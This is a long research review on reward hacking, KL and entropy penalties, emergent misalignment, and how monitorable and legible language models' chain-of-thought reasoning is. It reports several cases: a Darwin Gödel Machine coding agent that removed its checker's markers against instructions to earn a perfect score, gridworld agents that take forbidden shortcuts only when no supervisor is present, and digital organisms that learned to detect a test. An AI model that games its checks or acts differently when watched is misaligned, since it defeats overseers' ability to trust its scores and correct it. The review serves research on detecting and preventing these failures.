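The case most relevant to oversight comes from Charles Ofria's study of how self-copying digital organisms cope with high mutation rates, which used neither a fixed target nor a reward for diversity. Ofria wanted to stop the organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, so whenever a mutation occurred, his program measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs.

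Ofria then gave organisms in the test the same random mix of inputs as in the normal environment. This helped, but the organisms evolved to perform the tasks only some of the time when those tasks sped up their copying. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then copy itself faster in the normal environment. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

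The organisms in Ofria's experiment evolved to evade a test without any pressure for diversity. Selection favoured fast copying, and the test removed only the organisms that copied quickly while Ofria was measuring them. A developer who discards candidates during a search faces the same risk, because the search then favours candidates that pass the filter.

The anecdotes can't show whether diversity methods produce such results more often than fixed objectives do. The organizers selected memorable cases. Engineers also usually use fixed objectives, so most of the examples would probably involve them even if diversity methods were riskier. A fair comparison would use the same task and the same loophole, with and without pressure for diversity.

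### The coding agent that defeated its score

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues give even low-scoring coding agents in the archive some chance of becoming parents.

One experiment used the system to correct a fault in the underlying language model, which sometimes produced false claims that it had used software tools. An automatic check gave each agent a score between 0 and 2, averaged over three tasks. During 150 rounds, one agent scored 1.67 by partly solving the problem. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after two modifications without solving it. The second modification had removed the markers that the check used to detect the fault, despite an instruction to leave them unchanged.

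An agent that had really solved the problem would have received the same perfect score, so someone had to look beyond the score to discover the trick. It was then easy to explain, because the archive stored the code changes behind every agent. The researchers could compare this agent with its parent and see exactly how it had defeated the check.

The agent exploited a fixed measure, and nothing rewarded it for being different. The archive may even have limited the damage, because a search that kept only the highest scorer would have discarded the agent with the partial solution and kept the one that had defeated the check. However, Zhang and colleagues don't report running this experiment without the archive, so it is unclear whether broader exploration made the exploit more or less likely. They did find that agents gamed the score more often when they could see the checking code.

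Since only the agent's code changed, this is a case of reward hacking, not evidence that a network learned a new goal.

In later systems, a gamed score may affect more agents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's descendants are as a group. If one descendant games its score, the measure could also favour its relatives.

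### The case for open-endedness and the case for caution

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* argues that a superhuman AI would have to make new discoveries. A fixed dataset is unlikely to teach this skill, because people seldom record clearly how ideas and inventions develop. The system would instead have to try things, observe the results and build on them. The paper gives this as a reason to develop open-ended systems and to work on their safety at the same time.

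Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open Ended AI*, the revised version of their position paper, that unpredictability is part of what makes a system open-ended. They derive this from a definition in the earlier paper.

The definition imagines an observer who watches a series of products and tries to predict later ones. Let L(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting product T after seeing the first t products. A system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

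- Novelty: for any t and any later product T, there is a still later product T′ with L(t, T′) > L(t, T).
- Learnability: if t < t′ < T, then L(t′, T) < L(t, T).

The first condition means that, for someone who stops watching, there will always be later products that are harder to predict. The second means that someone who keeps watching gets better at predicting any given product. Sheth and colleagues base their conclusion on the first condition, but the second also matters to an overseer.

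Suppose the error in predicting product T after seeing the first t products is T − t. An engineer who stops watching after product 10 has an error of 10 for product 20, while one who keeps watching always has an error of 1 for the next product. An error of T × (T − t) also meets both conditions, but then an engineer who has seen every earlier product has an error of 11 for product 11 and 20 for product 20, and falls further behind despite watching constantly. The definition therefore implies that a single inspection will go out of date, but not that continuous oversight must fail.

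A product can also be hard to predict even when its goal is not. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* counts AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, as open-ended. Expert players considered some of its moves very unlikely, but they could be confident that it was playing to win. AlphaGo is also a counterexample to Sheth and colleagues' claim that open-ended systems don't optimize a fixed objective, because it had one and still meets the definition of open-endedness they adopt.

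Most of the claims in the two papers are arguments or consequences of the definition. A few rest on measurements that other researchers made.

| Claim | Made by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People win more often against AlphaGo after studying its play | *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* | Measurement |
| New abilities in AdA, an agent trained on a vast range of simulated tasks, begin to level off after about a month of training | *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* | Measurement, with some interpretation |
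| FunSearch, a program-writing system, needed about a million attempts to find a useful new method for packing items into bins | Sheth and colleagues | Measurement |
| An observer who stops learning will find some future products harder to predict | Both | Definition |
| Superhuman AI must be open-ended | *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* | Argument |
| Small early changes make open-ended systems diverge quickly and hard to trace | Sheth and colleagues | Argument, with partial support from replay studies |
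| Improving any two of speed, novelty and safety must make the third worse | Sheth and colleagues | Argument |

The AdA result suggests that real systems may stop producing new things long before the endless series in the definition becomes relevant. But AdA's limits came from the size of its network and the range of its tasks, so a larger system could continue for longer.

The claim about tracing combines two problems, reproducing a result and recording how the search reached it. Taylor and Hallam's runs did produce different results, which supports the concern about reproduction. But a developer can keep a complete record of how a search reached a result even if they can't reproduce it. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive was this kind of record. It worked well for short changes to readable code, but would be less informative if each step changed millions of parameters in a neural network.

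Sheth and colleagues consider the objection that open-ended systems might develop cooperative behaviour or make other systems more robust. They accept that both can happen, but argue that success in some settings doesn't show that such systems will reliably regulate themselves in others. The fox and toad examples support this caution, because the same kind of process was easy to steer in one but not the other.

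The papers differ less on safety than their titles suggest. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* also describes open-ended systems as "increasingly unpredictable by design" and treats human understanding and guidance as minimum requirements. It points out that if people could no longer understand a system's products, they could no longer learn from it, so the system would stop being open-ended for them. But this only changes what people should call the system, which could keep running and might still be understandable to a more capable AI observer.

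The claim that speed, novelty and safety must trade off is easier to test than the others. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest giving MAP-Elites one list of cells to fill with good solutions and another list of cells it must never fill. They also suggest a simpler test in which novelty search must discover as many behaviours as possible without ever trying one that makes a robot hit a wall. Researchers could run either test at several search speeds and count the violations, which would show how much novelty is lost at a given level of safety.

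## Do entropy bonuses and weak KL penalties lead to more reward hacking or misalignment?

There is little evidence that entropy bonuses either cause or prevent reward hacking. In the most direct experiment, a small bonus made no difference and a large one stopped the model from producing coherent text. The evidence on KL penalties is stronger. Removing the penalty can lead to much more hacking when the reward is easy to exploit, but it may do no harm, or even help, when the reward is reliable.

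Most of these experiments measured behaviour rather than learned goals. Studies of emergent misalignment come closest to measuring goals, because they test models on questions unlike those in training. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general.

### Two predictions

Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way the designers did not intend, as the coding agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine did when it removed the markers its checker relied on. A policy can't learn an exploit it never tries, but when it does try one, the reward reinforces it, so more exploration might lead to more hacking. Suppose a model finds an exploit once in 10,000 attempts on average, and training gives it 8 attempts at each of 1,000 questions. It has a 55% chance of finding the exploit at least once. If an entropy bonus makes the exploit five times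 as common, that chance rises to 98%.

More exploration could instead reduce hacking. A capable model may try the exploit first, and more varied attempts could help it find the intended solution before it settles on a strategy.

The outcome depends on which solution the model finds first and which earns more reward. Exploration can favour the intended solution only if that solution earns more. The coding assistant's exploit earned twice as much reward as an honest repair, so a policy that had tried every solution would still learn the exploit.

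### The gridworld experiment

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested this with the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzles from 2017 that they adapted into text for language models. The model receives a grid of characters and moves up, down, left or right, but the prompt doesn't explain the objective. In some puzzles, the model trains on an observed reward while the researchers separately record a hidden reward that measures how well it does what the designers wanted.

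In Boat Race, the designers want the agent to do laps of a track, and it earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. But it can also earn reward by stepping back and forth over a single arrow. In Absent Supervisor, the agent can take a shortcut across a forbidden tile. The hidden reward always penalizes the shortcut, but the observed reward penalizes it only when a supervisor is present, and the agent can see whether one is there.

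Çağatan and Zhao used GRPO to train four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. All four did very badly before training, so the gap between their observed and hidden rewards arose during training.

| Puzzle and model size | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| Boat Race, 7 and 14 billion | about 22 | about 0 |
| Absent Supervisor, 7 billion (two of three runs) | about 25 | about 10 |
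| Absent Supervisor, 14 billion | about 40 | about 25 |

Çağatan and Zhao then added an entropy bonus. With a coefficient of 0.01, the models settled on the same exploits as before. With 0.1, the models produced incoherent text and their rewards fluctuated at large negative values. Çağatan and Zhao report only these two settings and don't show the training curves. They list a KL penalty of 0.01 for all their runs, so the experiment doesn't show what an entropy bonus would do alone.

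They attribute the hacking to a failure of exploration, arguing that the models are competent enough to find a rewarding shortcut immediately and so never try the safe route. Their own numbers suggest a different explanation for two of the puzzles. In Absent Supervisor, the largest model's observed reward of about 40 was close to their estimate of the maximum, so it had little to gain from exploring further. A prompt that encouraged exploration did make a model explore more at first, but it still chose the shortcut once it had found it. In Boat Race, a much larger model that completed laps almost perfectly earned an observed reward of only 24, while the trained models earned 22 from the exploit, so the reward gave them almost no reason to prefer laps.

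Island Navigation is a fairer test of whether exploration helps, because its observed reward matches what the designers want. The agent must reach a goal without stepping into water. The smaller models learned to walk into the water, apparently because they mistook it for the goal. Drowning also ended the episode early, so they avoided the one-point penalty for each further step. Reaching the goal would have earned far more, and one run of the 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach it. The small entropy bonus made no difference even in this environment.

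One objection is that the prompt hides the objective, so the models may be confused rather than hacking. Çağatan and Zhao checked this by telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in Boat Race, with no further training. Its hidden reward rose from −9 to 22, so confusion was part of the problem. But the reasoning version of the same model scored 48 without that instruction.

A high score on the hidden reward can also misrepresent a model's goal. In a puzzle that tests whether an agent will accept being switched off, the reasoning model scored very well because it misidentified the interruption tile as an item to collect and walked into it.

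### Why random words don't produce new strategies

Çağatan and Zhao suggest that an entropy bonus varies individual tokens, whereas a policy must stick to a different course of action to escape an exploit. Suppose escaping takes six unusual moves in a row, and the policy makes each of them 5% of the time. It escapes once in 64 million attempts. If the chance of each unusual move doubles, it still escapes only once in a million attempts. A policy that chose the whole sequence at the start 5% of the time, and then kept to it, would escape once in 20 attempts.

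A larger entropy bonus makes both unusual moves and nonsense more common. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared a model's probabilities for the first token of its response before and after training with an ordinary entropy bonus. Before training, nearly all the probability was on meaningful tokens. Afterwards, the distribution was almost uniform, and many meaningless tokens ranked near the top. *Entropy Regularizing Activation* (2025) warns that forcing variety at every token can corrupt a whole response.

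The damage accumulates with length. If each token has a 1% chance of being nonsense, a 100-token response has a 37% chance of containing no nonsense, and a 1,000-token response has a 0.004% chance. This fits the results in *TRE* (2026), where a mild entropy bonus helped when outputs were short but became harmful as the maximum length increased.

The gridworld result is therefore weak evidence about exploration in general. Rewarding rare strategies, as Hu and colleagues do, might help a model find the intended solution where an entropy bonus fails, but it can also favour exploits.

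### Searching for failures deliberately

A broad search can also reduce bad behaviour if it is used to find failures, which training then discourages. As a model improves, it samples fewer bad outputs and so gets fewer chances to learn to avoid them. To address this, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, train a second model to find low-reward outputs, with an objective that favours covering many kinds of bad output over repeating one. The main model then learns to make those outputs less likely.

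In one test, a small model completed the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability that an output contained a word from a list of mostly swear words. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced that probability quickly but then barely lowered it further. The new method lowered it much more, with almost the same average reward. However, the method only works for outputs that receive a low reward. An exploit earns a high reward, so the search would miss it.

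Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, instead correct the reward before training. They consider a language model judge that is accurate on typical outputs but overrates a few rare ones. Experts who label typical outputs will seldom see the judge's mistakes, but a model trained against the judge will learn to produce the outputs it overrates. The researchers therefore ask experts to label outputs from a model already optimized against the faulty judge, with extra weight on the rarer ones.

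Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of overrated output that together make up 0.1% of what the model produces. According to the paper's theorem for a simplified case, about 20,000 labels chosen this way would cover every kind with 95% probability, while even 1.8 million labels on typical outputs would almost certainly miss some. In experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy (a tendency to flatter or agree with the user), correcting the judge with the specially chosen outputs reduced reward hacking, but correcting it with ordinary outputs did not.

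### What a KL penalty can prevent

The evidence on KL penalties is about distance from a reference model, not diversity. This distance matters for reward hacking because a reward that is accurate for the reference model's outputs may be wrong about very different outputs.

Developers often omit the KL penalty when an automatic check supplies the reward, but it remains common in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then trains the policy to score well on it. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that most implementations still use a KL penalty as of 2026.

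Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a policy moves away from its starting point. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. When they trained a policy against one of the smaller models, its score from the large one first rose and then fell. They fitted this "gold" score with the formula

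R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are fitted constants. The slope is α − β − β log d, so the gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). It returns to its starting level at d = exp(α/β), where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times as large as at the peak.

Gao and colleagues then varied the KL penalty. At any given distance, the gold score was the same with or without a penalty. The penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, and it widened the gap between that score and the one the policy was trained to maximize. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. If it holds more widely, a developer who uses a weak KL penalty but stops at the right time would lose nothing. But it is hard to know when to stop, because in real training there is no gold score to watch.

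### Rewards with heavy tails

A KL penalty can fail even when a policy stays very close to its reference. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, suppose that the measured reward U is the sum of the true value V and an error X. They ask what happens when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large errors are rare but not rare enough. Formally, X is heavy-tailed if

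exp(sx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every s > 0.

Errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reference policy's reward is heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. If the true value isn't heavy-tailed, such a policy has almost the same average true value as the reference policy, so its high reward comes almost entirely from errors.

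A policy can raise its average reward while staying close to the reference model by very occasionally producing an output with an enormous reward error. Suppose the reference model's chance of producing an output with a reward above t is 1/t³. A new policy produces such outputs with probability 10/t, which adds about 10 or more to its average reward. With t = 1,000, it produces them 1% of the time, and its KL divergence from the reference model is about 0.15. With t = 1,000,000, it produces them only once in 100,000 attempts, and the divergence is about 0.0003. The policy can therefore get the same gain in average reward with less and less divergence by seeking rarer and larger errors.

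If the reference model's chance of a reward above t were exp(−t), which is not heavy-tailed, the divergence would be about 10 in both cases. Larger errors would then be so rare that seeking them would not reduce the divergence.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. They can't exist when the reward is bounded, so the result doesn't apply to an automatic check that gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A model can still hack that kind of reward, but for a different reason.

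Kwa and colleagues also prove a more optimistic result. Suppose the error and the true value are independent, neither is heavy-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit. Weakening the KL penalty towards zero then raises the average true value without limit. But they think the error and the true value probably aren't independent in practice. For example, if the reward model makes its largest errors on mediocre answers, strong optimization can select those answers.

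They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text that one of the reward models would overrate. A policy that produced the best text from this search in 1% of its outputs would have a KL divergence of 13.35 but gain less than 0.03 in average reward. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible text, so it doesn't rule out heavy tails, but it found no sign that this kind of failure was common in those models.

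A different penalty can close the loophole. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use Rényi divergence, which for order 2 is

D₂(p‖q) = log Σ p(y)² / q(y).

Squaring p greatly increases the penalty for turning a very rare output into a slightly less rare one. In the 1/t³ example, the Rényi divergence rises from about 11.5 at t = 1,000 to 18.4 at t = 1,000,000, while the KL divergence falls almost to zero. They prove that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, limiting the Rényi divergence also limits the reward a policy can gain. In their experiments, which used artificially heavy-tailed rewards and deliberate attacks on the reward, Rényi penalties kept the measured reward closer to the true one than a KL penalty did.

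### Other ways to constrain training

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared a KL penalty with gradient regularization, which doesn't limit how far the model moves. They argue that exploits are often sharp peaks in the reward, where a small change to the model makes the reward fall steeply. Gradient regularization penalizes how steeply the reward changes with the model's parameters, so training tends to settle in flatter regions.

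They trained Qwen2.5 models on school maths problems with two kinds of reward. One came from an automatic check of the final answer and its format, and the other from a small language model acting as a judge. The table gives the percentage of new problems that the trained models solved.

| Reward and model size | No constraint | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check, 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
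| Automatic check, 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge, 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge, 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

When Ackermann and colleagues trained models against a judge, the models learned to fool it with excessive brackets and invented formatting tags. Without a constraint, this training reduced the share of problems the larger model solved from 37.5% to 1.9%. A KL penalty prevented most of the damage. When the reward came from an automatic check instead, the same kind of penalty made the smaller model worse and hardly affected the larger one. A weak KL penalty is therefore much riskier with a reward that the model can exploit.

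Ackermann and colleagues also tried resetting the reference model to the current policy at regular intervals. In the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, each reset multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/b) again, so i rounds have the same ideal result as one round with a penalty i times weaker. But in a summarization task, resets worked better than any fixed penalty the researchers tried. With a 1-billion-parameter model, resets raised the share of summaries that the evaluator preferred to a reference summary from 62.2% to 78.1%. The outcome therefore depends on the route that training takes as well as the strength of the penalty.

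Gradient regularization doesn't always prevent reward hacking. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on maths problems whose prompts contained a loophole. After one pass through the training data, the true reward, measured on problems without the loophole, was 0.19 with ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.39 with gradient regularization. After two passes, it was zero for both.

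The paper's own method restricts the directions in which the model's weights can change. It first trains the model briefly on clean examples and finds the few directions that account for most of the change. During reinforcement learning, it keeps only the part of each update that lies along those directions. With one, five or ten directions, the true reward after two passes was between 0.51 and 0.53.

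Restricting the directions delays hacking but may not prevent it. Deng and colleagues report that the versions with five and ten directions avoided hacking for about 200 updates. Based on their batch settings, two passes should take about 190 updates, so the favourable results may come from just before those versions began to hack. Every run also used a KL penalty of 0.001, which was clearly too weak to stop the hacking. Without runs at other strengths, we can't tell whether a stronger penalty would have worked as well as restricting the directions.

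### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* notes that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict this. Training can therefore change a model's behaviour more broadly than people expect, even without any pressure for diversity.

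Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether a KL penalty prevents emergent misalignment. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on bad examples from four fields, with and without a penalty for moving away from the original model. They then asked it general questions and had another language model judge whether its answers were misaligned. The table also shows how often the trained model gave bad answers in the field it was trained on.

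| Training data | General questions, no penalty | General questions, KL penalty | Same field, no penalty | Same field, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The KL penalty reduced misaligned answers to general questions by more than 90% in every case, but it also made the model learn less of what the examples taught. It could therefore also stop a customer from teaching a model something harmless but unusual. Kaczér and colleagues tested this with algebra problems in which symbols such as + and × had swapped meanings. Ordinary training raised accuracy on the three swapped versions to between 30% and 38%. With the penalty, accuracy stayed at 0% or 1%, the same as before training.

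The penalty did much less harm to performance on more realistic tasks. On questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, accuracy was 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. In reinforcement learning on school maths, the penalty lowered accuracy from 90.7% to 87.7%. Most of the figures come from single training runs, so the small differences are less certain than the failure on swapped symbols.

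Kaczér and colleagues got a better trade-off by adding about 5% ordinary, harmless examples to the training data. They chose examples that misaligned models found much less likely than the aligned model did. This reduced misaligned answers to general questions by 94% on average, and the model still learned the narrow task and the swapped symbols. As in the CoinRun experiments, a few well-chosen training examples ruled out an unwanted way of generalizing without keeping the policy close to its starting point.

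A developer who relaxes a KL penalty late in training may also lose the protection it gave earlier, even if the training data stay the same. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a forum post, describes using a KL penalty to make a model learn only the narrow bad behaviour. When training continued without the penalty, the model reverted to general misalignment. The post explains this by showing that the general solution fits the training data better for a given size of change to the model, and is less affected by small disturbances to the model.

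## Does preserving diversity make a model's written reasoning harder to monitor?

Preserving diversity might make a model's written reasoning harder to monitor, but the evidence is indirect. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An overseer can read it for signs of trouble, and a reward hack is easier to catch when the model describes it there. In one study of small models, reasoning was easier to monitor when the models' outputs varied less. In another, reinforcement learning made some models' reasoning harder to follow, and in a different way in each training run. Neither study varied an entropy bonus or a KL penalty, and both concern the legibility of reasoning rather than the goals that models learn.

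### How researchers score monitorability

Monitorability is how well a reader of a model's reasoning can tell what drives the model's behaviour. The reader, called the monitor, is usually a second language model. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2025 study from OpenAI, scores monitorability by multiplying the share of real cases that the monitor flags (its true-positive rate) by the share of innocent cases that it doesn't flag (its true-negative rate). A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because its true-negative rate is 0.

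To know what really drove an answer, researchers plant a hint. They ask the model the same question with and without a hint that points to a wrong answer, and the monitor has to judge from the reasoning whether the hint influenced the result. The model may sometimes choose that wrong answer anyway, so the score includes a correction. If the model gives the hinted answer with probability p₀ without the hint and p₁ with it, then R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ is the smallest share of the hinted answers that the hint can have caused. The score is

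min(1, T/R) · √(N₀N₁),

where T is the share of hinted answers that the monitor flags, and N₀ and N₁ are its true-negative rates without and with the hint.

Suppose a model gives the hinted answer 10 times in 100 without the hint and 50 times in 100 with it, so R is 0.8. The monitor flags 30 of those 50 answers, so T is 0.6 and the corrected true-positive rate is 0.75. If the true-negative rates are 95% and 90%, the score is about 0.69.

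*Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the correction gives only an upper bound on how often the monitor catches answers that the hint caused. In the example, the hint may have caused only 40 of the 50 answers. The figure of 0.75 assumes that all 30 flags fell on those 40. If 10 of the flags instead fell on the other 10 answers, which the model would have given anyway, the monitor caught only 20 of the 40. The true rate is therefore between 0.5 and 0.75.

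This can distort comparisons between models. A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.25 if the hint caused every hinted answer, but 0.5 if R is only one half. A model's score can therefore rise because the hint had less effect, even if its reasoning is no more informative. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released code for the score and added a filter to reduce the influence of questions where noise dominates, but the filter doesn't remove the gap between the two bounds.

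### Lower entropy and higher scores

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) tracked this score during RLVR in two models that could already produce long reasoning, one with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 4 billion. The main runs lasted up to 800 updates, and the reward depended only on correct answers and the required format. Each run used either one type of problem (maths, code, science or instruction-following) or a mixture. For instruction-following problems, a program checked whether the answer obeyed the constraints in the prompt.

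Hints in the multiple-choice questions included a claim that a Stanford professor favoured an answer, what looked like leaked grading code, and a statement that the model had gained unauthorized access to the solution. A 32-billion-parameter model was the monitor. The table gives average gains across the two models on science, code and general questions.

| Training data | Best gain in updates 0–300 | Further gain in updates 300–800 |
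|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Maths | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement came early, although the table exaggerates this. Xiong and colleagues measured the later gain from the best of several noisy scores in the first 300 updates, which overstates the early gain and understates the later one. The gains also depended on the training data. Training the 4-billion-parameter model on science lowered its monitorability slightly on science questions and considerably on code.

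Mixing all four kinds of data produced the largest later gain. Varied training problems can therefore help monitoring, but variety in the policy's answers seemed to have the opposite effect. Xiong and colleagues measured each checkpoint's average entropy per token on ordinary questions, and in most tests the checkpoints with lower entropy had higher monitorability. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the correlation for the smaller model was about −0.82, where −1 would be a perfect negative correlation. They suggest that training narrows the model onto a few reasoning patterns, which are easier to follow.

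Their experiment on difficulty fits this explanation. After training on easy maths problems, the smaller model had an average monitorability of 0.39, compared with 0.21 after training on hard ones. The model rarely solved the hard problems, so it received few rewards that could narrow its answers. But it also learned less maths from them, which could equally explain the difference.

### Would an entropy bonus undo the gain?

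If low entropy makes reasoning easier to monitor, an entropy bonus should make monitoring harder. The correlation only weakly supports this prediction because the checkpoints being compared also differ in how much they were trained. Entropy usually falls fastest early in RLVR, which is also when monitorability rose most, so training could have caused both changes separately. Xiong and colleagues didn't run the experiment that would separate these explanations, which is to keep entropy high in some runs and let it fall in others.

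A model's entropy per token can also come mostly from its choice of words. Even if varied wording confuses a monitor, keeping both an algebraic and a geometric solution may not confuse it.

The monitorability score may reflect how much a model draws on its prompt rather than how transparent its reasoning is. Xiong and colleagues examined attention, the weights that determine how much a network draws on each earlier token when it produces a new one. Checkpoints with higher monitorability attended more to the prompt, both while reasoning and while answering, but they tended to attend less to their reasoning when answering. The hint is in the prompt, so a model that keeps returning to the prompt is more likely to mention the hint, whether or not the written reasoning determines its answer. Xiong and colleagues warn that this could create a "false sense of monitorability".

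They checked for this by changing the conclusion of a piece of reasoning and seeing whether the final answer changed with it. In the larger model, checkpoints that scored well on the hints also tended to do well on this test. In the smaller model, the two measures agreed well on maths but less consistently on general questions, which include MedQA. The −0.82 correlation therefore comes from an area where it is less clear that the score measures dependence on the reasoning.

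### Drift away from human language

A monitor also needs to understand the words. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study how a model's reasoning moves away from ordinary human language. They define a policy's language drift as

LD(p) = E[KL(h‖p)],

where h is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write, p is the policy's distribution, and E is the average over prompts. They prove three theorems about it:

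- RLVR that rewards only the final answer sets no upper limit on drift.
- Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example solutions, does set a finite limit.
- For any limit on drift, a looser limit allows a higher expected reward.

The proof of the first theorem uses a policy that always writes the reasoning people would be least likely to write, followed by the answer most likely to be right. Mixing more of this policy into the starting model never lowers the reward, but the drift grows without limit. This shows that the reward permits unreadable reasoning, not that training will produce it. The second theorem holds because the example solutions stay at a fixed distance from human language, but that distance may be large, so a particular fine-tuned model could still drift further than a particular model trained with RLVR.

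Sullivan and Koller's definition of drift counts changes in a model's answers as well as in its reasoning, so their third theorem doesn't show that developers must give up readable reasoning to get the best performance, although they conclude roughly that. Suppose people answer a question correctly 60% of the time, and a model writes each piece of reasoning with the same probability as people do. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the answer doesn't depend on which reasoning comes before it. If the model answers correctly 90% of the time, its drift is 0.31. At 99% the drift is 1.2, and at 99.9999% it is 4.9. If the model never made a mistake, its drift would be infinite, even though its reasoning would still match people's.

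Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that drift can come entirely from the answers, but reply that if a model writes a faulty human argument and then gives the right answer, the words of the argument no longer mean what they used to. This is reasonable for problems that people usually get wrong, but their definition also counts the loss of diversity itself as drift. A model could write only the clear, correct arguments that people sometimes produce. It would earn the maximum reward and anyone could follow its reasoning, yet its drift would be infinite because it never wrote the faulty arguments.

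The theorem also doesn't specify how much reward a model would lose under a given limit on drift, and Sullivan and Koller didn't test it experimentally. They do cite some practical evidence of a trade-off. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a model trained with reinforcement learning, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and a penalty for this made the reasoning more readable but lowered performance. In another study they cite, removing illegible passages from models' reasoning considerably reduced performance, so the models were apparently using text that people couldn't understand.

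### Thirty training runs

Sullivan and Koller trained three small base models, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, on school maths problems, using either RLVR or supervised fine-tuning. They ran each combination of model and method with five random seeds, for 30 runs in total. To measure legibility, they cut each piece of reasoning off at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through. Three other models then guessed the answer the trained model would give, without seeing the question. Reasoning counted as more legible if they guessed that answer more often.

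The table compares RLVR with fine-tuning at the checkpoints where their accuracy was closest. The legibility figures are areas between the two methods' curves, so the sign matters more than the size. A negative figure means reasoning from RLVR was less legible.

| Measure | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the untrained model, counting its first or last answer | 8% | 3% | 61% |
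| Best accuracy after RLVR | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Best accuracy after fine-tuning | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility to other models | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Legibility to models trained the same way with other seeds | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.39 |

RLVR made Llama's and Gemma's reasoning less legible than fine-tuning did, but made almost no difference for Qwen. Sullivan and Koller attribute the difference between models to how new the task was to each one. Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after answering, while the other two had to learn new behaviour. This is plausible, but three models from different families are too few to rule out other explanations.

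The drift was mild. In one problem, a groomer charges $100 with a 30% discount. Llama trained with RLVR wrote that the dog cost $100, took off the discount and correctly concluded that the grooming cost $70. Each sentence was readable, but "the cost of the dog" had come to mean the price of grooming it. Even clear reasoning scores badly on the legibility test if the answer becomes apparent only in the last few words.

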